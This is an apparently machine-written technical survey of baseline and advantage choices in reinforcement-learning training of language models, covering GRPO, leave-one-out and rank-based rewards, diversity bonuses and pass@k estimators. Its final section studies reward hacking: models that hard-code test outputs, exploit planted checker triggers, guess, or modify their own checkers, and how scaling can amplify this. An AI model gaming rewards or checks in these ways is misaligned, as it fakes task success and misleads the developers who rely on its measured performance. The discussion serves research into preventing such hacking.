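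In this setting, Cao and colleagues show that shifting the baseline down slightly acts as pessimism, which means distrusting high reward estimates for behavior that is rare in the data. Their performance guarantee for the plain group average requires samples that cover every policy the model could represent, but with the shift, the samples need to cover only the comparison policy. The shift in their proof shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of prompts, so the proof does not support a fixed value such as −0.1.

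In a later comparison under one off-policy setting, reported in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics tests and GRPO averaged 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored higher than GRPO on the easier tests, such as MATH-500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but lower on the 2025 AIME (14.2% against 18.5%).

### One baseline for several policy versions

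When a batch mixes samples from several versions of the policy, a developer could subtract each version's own average reward or one average for all of them. *DORA* compares the two. If the importance ratios are exact, both leave the expected update unchanged. The variance with the shared baseline minus the variance with separate ones is

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[B_k\,(V_k - \bar V)^2\big] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_k(V_k,\, C_k)$$

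Here $V_k$ is the average reward of version $k$, $\bar V$ the average over versions, $B_k$ the mean squared length of the weighted score, and $C_k$ the covariance between that squared length and the reward. The first term is the variance added by ignoring differences between versions, and it is never negative. The second can have either sign because neither baseline minimizes the variance, so separate averages are not always better.

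In practice, the difference is probably negligible when staleness is tightly limited. *DORA* measured an improvement of 0.113 percentage points per step, or 0.34 points over three versions. If two equally common versions differ by 0.34 points, $(V_k - \bar V)^2$ is about 0.000003, compared with a reward variance of about 0.24. If the same rate of improvement continued for 250 steps, the gap would be 28 points and the squared term would be about 0.02, which is no longer negligible.

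Separate averages for each policy version can also be misleading. In *DORA*'s logs, fresh samples had a pass rate of 58.9% and samples one version old had 55.6%, but among problems of similar difficulty the gap was at most 0.6 points. Harder problems take longer to answer, so their responses are more likely to finish after an update. The separate averages would have mostly reflected which prompts finished late.

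The analysis also assumes exact ratios, but DORA uses PPO-style clipping. With clipped ratios, switching between the baselines can change the expected update as well as its variance.

### Random rewards

Rewards unrelated to the response can test these results. If a coin flip decides each reward, the reward and score are independent, so their covariance is zero. With a valid baseline and fresh samples, the expected update is then zero, and the model should change only through random noise in the updates.

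*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy reward checkers. The gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

The original explanation was clipping. Limiting the ratio would not be enough by itself, because centered random rewards average zero whatever weight a sample gets. But in PPO the upper limit $1+\epsilon$ applies only to positive advantages and the lower limit $1-\epsilon$ only to negative ones. If the advantage is $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability, what remains on average for one token is

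$$\frac{a}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho\,\psi_t;\ \rho < 1-\epsilon\big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho\,\psi_t;\ \rho > 1+\epsilon\big]\Big)$$

where each expectation counts only tokens that meet the condition after the semicolon. The update raises tokens that have lost more than 20% of their probability and lowers those that have gained more than 20%. A token that started above 83% can never gain 20%, so it can be raised but never lowered. *Exploration vs Exploitation* states the asymmetry in terms of room to grow, since a likely token can gain far more probability than a rare one before reaching the upper limit. Training on noise would therefore strengthen existing habits. For Qwen2.5-Math, the proposed habit is reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to help on these problems.

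*Checking the Checkers* describes two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second explanation is that the gains come from the strength of the model, and that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal. The evidence offered for it is that random rewards also improved models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen alone would not explain.

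These explanations partly overlap, because clipping could bring out a memorized answer. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open. According to the formula above, the systematic push should disappear if training takes one step per batch on fresh samples from a matching engine. A large gain that persisted under those conditions would have to come from chance or from how it was measured.

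## Rewards that are themselves comparisons

A baseline is part of the gradient estimator and changes the noise in an update but, with fresh samples, not the goal of training. Some developers instead put a comparison into the reward itself, for example by rewarding a response for beating a reference answer or for differing from the rest of its group. This can change the goal, and subtracting a group average from the reward can change it again.

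### Subtracting a reference answer's reward

Suppose a developer keeps one reference answer per prompt, such as an answer from the model before reinforcement learning, and subtracts its reward $r_{\text{ref}}$ from the reward of every response. The group average falls by the same amount, so the reference cancels:

$$(r_i - r_{\text{ref}}) - (\bar r - r_{\text{ref}}) = r_i - \bar r$$

The reference therefore has no effect on GRPO or the leave-one-out method. In a method without a group average, it acts as an ordinary baseline that depends only on the prompt.

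Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, used this kind of subtraction with PPO. Before training, they sampled $k$ answers to each prompt from the starting model. The contrastive reward is

$$r(x,y) - \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k r(x, y_j^{\text{base}})$$

They argue that the subtraction penalizes unreliable rewards. In their analysis, the reward model wrongly approves bad answers at rate $c_0$ and wrongly rejects good ones at rate $c_1$, and the contrastive reward is multiplied by $1-c_0-c_1$. But the plain reward averages $c_0 + (1-c_0-c_1)\,p$, where $p$ is the true success rate, so its gradient is multiplied by the same factor even without reference answers.

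The method did better than plain PPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, though it is unclear by how much. On prompts that test harmlessness, evaluators (GPT-4, with human annotators for unclear cases) preferred its responses 32.4% of the time and PPO's 14.7%, with ties in the rest. On a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, the contrastive version won 54.4% of comparisons under one outside reward model and 77.2% under another. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the two rewards' running averages. This ratio can be very large early in training, when the model is close to its starting point and the contrastive reward averages about zero. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger steps, or from a weaker penalty relative to the reward.

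### Passing the difference through a sigmoid

The reference no longer cancels if the difference passes through a nonlinear function, usually the sigmoid $\sigma$ from reward-model training. The sigmoid turns the difference into the estimated probability that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference answer.

Take a group of three responses with rewards of 0, 2 and 4. The table shows their advantages after subtracting the group average.

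| Reward used for training | Response with 0 | Response with 2 | Response with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r - r_{\text{ref}}$, any reference | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, reference reward of 0 | −0.29 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, reference reward of 4 | −0.19 | −0.09 | +0.29 |

Training makes the middle response more likely when the reference answer is weak and less likely when it is strong. The sigmoid preserves the order of the responses, so the best single response to a prompt stays the same. But it changes how much each improvement raises the reward. This affects how training trades off one prompt against another, and reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

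Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested subtracting a reference reward and applying the logarithm of the sigmoid, both separately and together. Subtracting the reference reward alone left performance unchanged, as expected for a baseline. Applying the log-sigmoid alone made performance worse. Without a reference, the curve flattens at an arbitrary level of quality, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The two steps together beat raw rewards at every distance from the starting model.

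They give an example of what the transformation prevents. Suppose two responses would beat the reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and a penalty strength of 1, training multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid without the logarithm, averaged over $M$ reference answers, and call the method Preference As Reward (PAR):

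$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^m\big)$$

They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO for one pass through the data. The table compares several versions of the reward. The win rate is measured against the starting model and adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10. An AI judge graded both.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
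|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Running mean subtracted, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

With the raw reward, the reward model's ratings kept rising while the responses became almost worthless. PAR avoided this, but so did linearly rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1. Much of PAR's benefit may therefore come from making rewards smaller, which gives the critic an easier target and strengthens the penalty relative to the reward. Consistent with this, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate under raw rewards. The sigmoid's shape seems to matter more in longer training. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell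 with rescaled rewards but stayed high with PAR. Fu and colleagues note that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly gives developers more time to stop before quality declines.

PAR helped less with GRPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw rewards and ended near 62% with PAR. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, raw rewards finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the absence of a critic. Standard-deviation scaling is another likely reason. If three responses exceed the reference reward by 4, 5 and 6, their sigmoids differ by less than 0.02, which on its own should slow training. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00, about as large as with raw rewards.

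### Ranking the responses in a group

A more radical option is to discard the reward model's numbers and keep only their order. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, call this Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards. If the best response in a group has rank 1 and there are no ties, the reward is

$$\frac{G - \text{rank}}{G-1}$$

which runs from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst.

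Their argument for ranking rewards starts from how reward models learn. The training loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected response grows, so nothing in the loss limits the size of the rewards. A single extreme reward can then distort a whole group. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 20, the average is 6.5, and the second-best response gets a negative advantage close to that of the worst. With ranks, the advantages are −0.5, −0.17, +0.17 and +0.5. Ranks also stay the same if the reward model's scale drifts during training. However, GRPO's scaling already cancels any drift that multiplies a group's rewards by a constant or adds a constant to them, so ranking helps GRPO mainly with outliers and with drift that stretches some reward gaps more than others.

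Ranking discards the size of reward differences. Rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 20, so a group with nearly equal rewards contributes as much as one with a clear winner, even though its order may be mostly noise. Ranking can also favor the behavior with the lower average reward. Suppose one way of opening an essay always leads to a reward of 5, and another leads to 6 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 5 against 3.6, but the second wins 60% of comparisons between them, so training on ranks favors it.

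Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing tasks with two existing reward models. Replacing the rewards with their ranks raised the WritingBench score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. Training with a new reward model that ranks several responses together raised the score to 81.3. The new reward model was also trained on different data, so ranking may not explain the larger gain.

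For mathematics, the method adds a small bonus for rank to the checker's reward, which gives a signal even when every response is correct or every response is wrong. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 36.3% with GRPO to 38.0%. Ordering equally correct responses at random still gave 37.5%, so most of the gain did not come from judging quality. That part of the gain may come from a clipping rule, which keeps a correct answer's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong answer's from rising above 0.001. If the random version kept this rule, training made the responses in all-correct groups more likely and those in all-wrong groups less likely, much as with the fixed reference level of 0.5 described earlier.

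### When a reward depends on the rest of the group

A response's rank depends on the other responses in the group, and so does a reward for diversity. The leave-one-out baseline is valid when the other responses' rewards don't depend on the response being scored. Rank and diversity rewards break this condition, even though the responses are still sampled independently.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out the consequence. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that response $y$ can expect with random groupmates, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that its $G-1$ groupmates can expect. Assume the reward treats all groupmates alike. If the goal is the group's average reward, making $y$ more likely matters in both ways, and the true gradient is

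$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y))\,\psi(y)\big]$$

Given $y$, the leave-one-out baseline has an expected value of $\text{ext}(y)/(G-1)$, so the expected update per response is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y) - \frac{\text{ext}(y)}{G-1}\Big)\psi(y)\Big]$$

The group mean gives the same direction. For ordinary rewards, $\text{ext}(y)$ is a constant, which drops out because the score function averages to zero. For rewards that depend on the group, the effect on groupmates has a weight of $-1/(G-1)$ instead of $+1$, so a response gains advantage by lowering its groupmates' rewards.

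A baseline from outside the group, such as an average over other prompts, gives this effect a weight of 0. Gao and colleagues argue that a developer might want a weight of 1 to improve the group as a whole, or 0 to improve each response with the others held fixed, but is unlikely to want a negative weight. GRPO's weight approaches 0 as $G$ grows, so larger groups never bring it to the optimum for the group as a whole.

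### A diversity bonus

Suppose each response earns a reward for quality plus $\lambda$ times the share of groupmates that give a different answer. Let $d(y)$ be the chance that a random response from the policy differs from $y$. The response's own expected bonus is $\lambda\,d(y)$. It also adds $\lambda/(G-1)$ to the bonus of each groupmate that differs from it, which comes to another $\lambda\,d(y)$ over the $G-1$ groupmates. The true gradient therefore gives $\lambda\,d(y)$ a weight of 2. With the group mean, the weight relative to quality is

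$$1 - \frac{1}{G-1} = \frac{G-2}{G-1}$$

| Group size | Weight with the group mean | Share of the true weight | Factor on $\lambda$ that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6/7 | 3/7 | 7/3 |
| Very large | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

If there are only two responses and they differ, both earn the bonus, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. Dividing by the standard deviation does not restore it.

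To test the prediction, Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to choose among four options with quality rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and set $\lambda$ to 1. The policy that maximizes the group's average reward chooses these options 54%, 29%, 14% and 4% of the time. With the group mean, the model always chose the best option at $G=2$ and chose it 88% of the time at $G=4$, as the theory predicts. Tripling $\lambda$ at $G=4$ made the model choose the options in the intended proportions.

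Such retuning does not work for every diversity reward. DARLING, a method from 2025, multiplies a response's quality $q$ by a factor that grows with its average distance from its groupmates. In a group of two at distance $d$, the first response's advantage is

$$\tfrac12\,(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d)$$

A larger $\lambda$ only strengthens the push toward the better of the two responses, with the largest effect when they differ most. No value of $\lambda$ exactly restores the true gradient for larger groups either.

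### Team-GRPO

The correction that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, rewards each response for what it adds to the group. Let $R(S)$ be the total reward of a set of responses $S$, calculated as if $S$ were the whole group. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = R(\text{group}) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{group without } i)$$

This is $G$ times the change in the average reward when response $i$ is added to the group. The second term does not depend on response $i$, so it is a valid baseline, and the first term includes the response's effect on every reward in the group.

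With $G=2$, removing a response leaves no pair to compare, so Team-GRPO estimates the baseline from the other response and the rest of the batch. Suppose two responses each have a quality of 0.8, with $\lambda = 2$ in the DARLING reward. If they are completely different, the total reward is 4.8, and if they are identical, it is 1.6. GRPO gives both responses an advantage of zero in either case. With a baseline of 3.2, Team-GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.6 in the first case and −1.6 in the second.

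For rewards built from pairwise distances, the method reuses distances that the training code has already computed. If a judge must rate whole sets, the method needs $G$ more judgments per group. The method also adds noise. In one example of a diversity bonus, its gradient variance at equal step size was 5.3 times that of the leave-one-out method at $G=3$, 1.7 times at $G=4$, 2.1 times at $G=8$ and 1.1 times at $G=16$. Using more prompts per batch reduces this noise but not the leave-one-out method's bias, which in the same example was between 39% and 86% of the length of the true gradient.

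### Opinion surveys and open-ended prompts

In the first of two larger experiments, the 9-billion-parameter model answered survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA as if it were a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The goal was to match the country's distribution of answers, $t$. A response $y$ earned $2t(y)$ minus the share of groupmates that gave the same answer. On average this equals a constant minus the squared distance between the model's distribution and $t$, so the group's average reward correctly measures how well the model matches the country's distribution.

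The table shows that squared distance on 510 unseen questions after 200 training steps. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Method | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without standard-deviation scaling | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 0.131 | not run | not run |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

At $G=2$, the penalty for repeating a groupmate's answer cancels out, leaving only the reward for popular answers. The model therefore learned to give the majority answer nearly every time and ended up further from human opinion than before training. Gao and colleagues had predicted this before the run. They ran the baseline from outside the group only once, because it should give the same expected update at every group size.

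Poly-EPO, an earlier method that averages over subsets of the group, follows the same gradient as Team-GRPO and did about as well at $G=4$ and $G=8$. It cannot run when the set it optimizes is the whole group, as it is at $G=2$.

The second experiment used open-ended prompts and the DARLING reward with $\lambda=2$. NoveltyBench draws ten responses per prompt, counts the distinct ones and computes a utility by adding up the quality of the new ones. The results are averages over three runs.

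| Model | Utility | Distinct responses | Quality of the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, $G=2$ | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=2$ | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, $G=8$ | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, $G=8$ | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

The model trained with GRPO at $G=2$ answered 23 in seven of ten attempts when asked for a random prime below 50, while the one trained with Team-GRPO gave six different primes. A smaller $\lambda$ helped GRPO at $G=2$, but its best utility was only 3.83. GRPO also moved the model further from its starting point, but Team-GRPO still performed better when comparing checkpoints at equal distances from that point.

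GRPO gave better first responses than Team-GRPO at both group sizes. A developer who needs one good answer and does not care about variety would have little reason to use Team-GRPO or any diversity reward.

### Win rates within a group

The rank reward in *From Absolute to Relative* is a response's win rate, the share of other responses in its group that it outranks. These win rates always average 1/2 because every win is another response's loss. No change to the policy can raise the group's average reward, so the true gradient of that average is zero, yet training on win rates still changes the model.

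The theorem accounts for this. Since the total is constant, whatever a response wins its groupmates lose, and $\text{ext}(y)$ equals a constant minus $\text{own}(y)$. The true gradient adds the two and gets zero. The leave-one-out baseline subtracts $\text{ext}(y)/(G-1)$, which leaves

$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{own}(y)\,\psi(y)\big]$$

Here $\text{own}(y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats another sample from the current policy, so the update makes responses more likely if they tend to beat such samples. The average of $\text{own}(y)$ stays at 1/2 as the policy improves, because the responses and the samples they are compared with improve equally fast.

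In this case, a response's effect on its groupmates is a side effect of the measurement, which the developer wants training to ignore. Team-GRPO would give every response an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing. If the judge's preferences are consistent, training on win rates moves the model toward the responses the judge ranks highest. But if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy can keep cycling among them, because the update does not follow the gradient of any fixed objective. When a developer adds a win rate to an ordinary reward, subtracting the group mean gives the win rate $G/(G-1)$ times its intended weight, which is double at $G=2$.

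### Training for the best of several attempts

Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Training directly for pass@k also makes each response's reward depend on the rest of its group. The obvious design gives every response a reward of 1 if any response in its group is correct. All rewards in the group are then equal, so subtracting the group mean makes every advantage zero and provides no learning signal.

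If attempts are independent and rewards are 0 or 1, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Its gradient is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. For $k=4$, this factor is 2.9 at $p=0.1$, 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 0.004 at $p=0.9$. The expected update for a single prompt therefore has the same direction as in ordinary training. Pass@k changes only how much each prompt counts, with nearly all the weight on hard prompts. It does not directly reward variety among correct answers.

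Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived unbiased estimators that use a group larger than $k$. The first gives each response the average result of all sets of $k$ responses that contain it. Wrong responses can also get a positive value, because a set succeeds if any response in it is correct. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that this makes some wrong responses more likely, even though the estimator is unbiased.

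An ordinary leave-one-out baseline would reduce the noise but introduce bias, because the value of every other response depends on the one being scored. Walder and Karkhanis remove this dependence by leaving that response out of every value used in its baseline. Most of their experiments use a variant that compares the best reward in a set with the best reward in the same set without that response. A correct answer then gets credit only when all the others in its set are wrong.

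Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that this variant never gives a negative advantage, which is like setting the baseline too low. They subtract a leave-two-out baseline. To compute it for response $i$, they calculate the value of every other response $j$ by comparing $j$ only with responses other than $i$, then average these values. With this baseline, the advantages in every group sum to zero and the gradient stays unbiased.

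The table shows each method's values for a group of eight answers, two of them correct, with $k=4$. It omits a constant factor shared by the three pass@k estimators.

| Method | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leave-one-out | 0.857 | −0.286 |
| Average result of sets containing the response | 1 | 0.714 |
| Improvement over the rest of the set | 0.571 | 0 |
| Improvement with the leave-two-out baseline | 0.429 | −0.143 |

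The last row is exactly half the first. With rewards of 0 and 1, advantages that sum to zero can differ from the ordinary ones only by a common factor across the group, so here too pass@k amounts to reweighting. For $k=4$, the factor is zero when fewer than four of the eight answers are wrong. The estimators also handle graded rewards, where the goal is the highest reward among $k$ attempts and the advantages can differ from the ordinary ones by more than a common factor.

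In training on mathematics problems, optimizing for eight attempts gave the expected trade. The table shows accuracy on MATH in percent.

| Model | Trained for | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | pass@1 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | pass@8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | pass@1 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | pass@8 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

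Walder and Karkhanis report that changing $k$ during training can improve both measures. Takashiro and colleagues found that the leave-two-out baseline lowered gradient variance by an average of 77.4% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with the version that has no negative advantages. It also raised average pass@256 on five mathematics tests by 2.4% for that model and by 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

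## How relative scoring can worsen reward hacking

Estimating a reward's gradient accurately does not help if the reward measures the wrong thing. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Subtracting a valid baseline does not cause reward hacking, but practical methods also scale advantages, judge responses only against a small group and add several rewards together. These steps can make a hack spread faster, and in some cases they make training reinforce a hack that it would otherwise discourage.

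### What a valid baseline leaves unchanged

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition, under which a reward is hackable if some policy earns more of the measured reward on average than another policy but less of the true reward. The definition involves only rewards and policies, so the choice of baseline does not affect whether a reward is hackable.

Suppose a model solves a programming problem honestly 30% of the time, exploits a flaw in the tests 1% of the time and fails otherwise. The tests give a reward of 1 to both honest solutions and exploits, so the average reward is 0.31. If each kind of response has its own parameter, the expected update to the exploit's parameter is $0.01 \times (1-0.31) = 0.0069$ for a step size of 1. This expected update is the same with no baseline, with a critic used only as a baseline, or with the average reward of the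 other responses as the baseline. A good baseline reduces the noise in learning the exploit, as it does for any rewarded response.

*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that fits this account. The researchers planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted wrong answers containing a trigger. The loss of accuracy tracked the product from the example above, the advantage of using the trigger times its initial frequency. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because honest answers passed more often.

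### Small gaps count as much as large ones

Suppose a group contains four honest answers with a reward of 1.0 and four exploits with a reward of 1.2. The average is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so GRPO gives the honest answers an advantage of −1 and the exploits +1. If the gap were only 0.002, the advantages would be the same, apart from the effect of the small constant in the divisor. Without scaling by the standard deviation, the advantages would be ±0.1 in the first case and ±0.001 in the second. Scaling therefore makes a slight preference in the reward model, which may be an error, affect training as strongly as a large one. As Gao and colleagues point out, in a group of two, scaling keeps only the sign of the gap.

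This can reverse the expected update for a single prompt when there are three or more reward levels, but not when rewards are 0 or 1, because every success then gets the same reward.

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a short one. On a hard problem, half of the model's responses are short guesses, which are always wrong, and half are long, honest attempts, which are correct 20% of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.18 on average and a guess earns 0.1, so the expected update without scaling makes guesses less likely.

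However, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. In these groups, guesses get a reward of 0.1 and failed attempts get 0, and scaling produces the same advantages as if the rewards were 1 and 0. With four guesses and four failed attempts, each guess gets +1 and each attempt gets −1. Averaged over all groups, the advantages of the guesses sum to about +0.9 per group with scaling and −0.14 without it. Scaling therefore makes guessing more likely, even though the developer's reward favors honest attempts.

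Li and colleagues identify this loss of the weight on hard prompts and report experiments that fit it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with one reward for correctness and a second, deliberately flawed reward for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have negative answers. At every weight they gave the flawed reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, the model eventually gave negative answers almost all the time, though lower weights delayed this. Accuracy ended at 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. A 4-billion-parameter model avoided this failure at a weight of 0.1, but a reward for brevity at the same weight reduced its responses to bare guesses.

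These runs do not isolate the effect of scaling. If correctness is worth 0.9 and the flawed reward 0.1, the exploit yields a higher average reward on any prompt where honest attempts succeed less than 11% of the time, whether or not the algorithm scales the rewards. *Multi-Reward Hacking* weights the two rewards equally in its main comparison of estimators, so that comparison does not test whether removing the scaling would prevent the collapse at a weight of 0.1.

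Gao and colleagues give more direct evidence that scaling can change what a model learns from a single prompt, although their reward was a diversity bonus, not an exploit. In groups of four, the best option's predicted long-run share was 87.5% without scaling and 68.6% with it. The model trained with scaling ended at 69.5%.

### Rare successes get a large advantage

If one of 16 responses succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, compared with 1 for each success when eight succeed. The advantage is the same whether the model solved the problem, guessed the answer or exploited the checker.

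Scaling causes only part of this difference. Without it, the lone success would get 0.94 and a success in the even group would get 0.5, because rare successes exceed the average by more. Scaling about doubles the ratio between them, from 1.9 to 3.9. This also helps the model learn from a genuine breakthrough. The danger is greatest on problems that the model cannot solve honestly, where any success is likely to be an exploit or an error. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, when a policy can modify its own checker, hacking takes hold most easily where legitimate reward is scarce.

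Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, studied the case of guessing. They write the success rate as

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and $p_g$ is the probability of getting it some other way when reasoning fails. On a question with four options, $p_g$ is about 0.25. If $p_r = 0.1$, then $p = 0.325$ and only 31% of the correct answers come from reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the part of the training signal that comes from the other 69% the spurious advantage.

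Training does not favor guessing on average, even though a lucky guess gets as much credit as a reasoned answer. A guess succeeds 25% of the time, below the average of 32.5%, so its average advantage is negative. With 0-or-1 rewards, scaling does not change that sign. This reasoning does not apply to an exploit that always works, because it has no failures to offset its successes. Lone successes are also uncommon on multiple-choice questions, since a model that guesses at random gets exactly one of 16 responses right only about 5% of the time.

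To remove the large advantages, Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance. In a group with $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers, it sets

$$A_{\text{correct}} = 1, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{n_+}{n_-}$$

These are GRPO's advantages multiplied by $\sqrt{n_+/n_-}$. The factor is the same for every response in the group, so SignBalance only changes the weight of each prompt and cannot distinguish a guess from a reasoned answer. For large groups, the objective becomes $-\log(1-p)$, which gives an improvement at $p = 0.9$ nine times the weight of one at $p = 0.1$.

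Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 7,500 MATH problems with 16 responses per problem, then tested it on four benchmarks with open answers and four with a limited set of answers. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on a different, harder set of eight benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | 0.5B model | 3B model |
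|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| PPO | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| GRPO without scaling (Dr. GRPO) | 34.2 | 42.5 |
| GRPO | 34.2 | 42.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 34.8 | 43.1 |
| DAPO | 36.3 | 42.6 |
| SignBalance | 36.6 | 43.8 |

For the smaller model, SignBalance improved most over GRPO on multiple-choice tests, scoring 71.9% against 65.6% on SAT mathematics and 35.4% against 29.5% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. It scored lower than GRPO on MATH-500, which has no answer choices, with 53.6% against 56.6%. A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with SignBalance averaged 37.8% on six question-answering tests, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, the agent whose setup it follows. The other search agents in that comparison differ from it in more than the estimator.

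*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* is weak evidence that scaling worsens reward hacking. Its main limitation is that it tested guessing rather than exploits that reliably fool a checker. The results also give little support to the proposed explanation. Removing the standard deviation removes much of the amplification, yet Dr. GRPO scored no better than GRPO at either size. The training problems also offered few chances to guess correctly. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of them as having a limited set of answers, but they estimate that a random guess of the right type would succeed on only about 1.5% of all the problems. They also selected each run's best checkpoint by its average test score, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate more.

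### A bad answer in a worse group

Subtracting a group average scores each response only relative to the others in its group. If four responses receive −2 and four receive −1, the average is −1.5, so the second four get an advantage of +0.5 even if all eight are wrong. This can happen only if the reward distinguishes among wrong responses, which a 0-or-1 reward does not.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, prevent such positive advantages with an absolute threshold $c$, the lowest reward that counts as correct. The baseline is

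$$b = \max(c,\ \bar r)$$

While the group average is below $c$, every response that scores below $c$ gets a negative advantage. Once the average exceeds $c$, the method subtracts the group average instead, so good responses are scored relative to one another.

Garg and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to judge which of two candidate answers was correct. A confident correct judgment earned 1, a hesitant correct one 0.5, a tie or a mildly wrong judgment −1, and a confidently wrong one −2. They set the threshold to zero. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the responses were wrong but got a positive advantage. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts, in percent.

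| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

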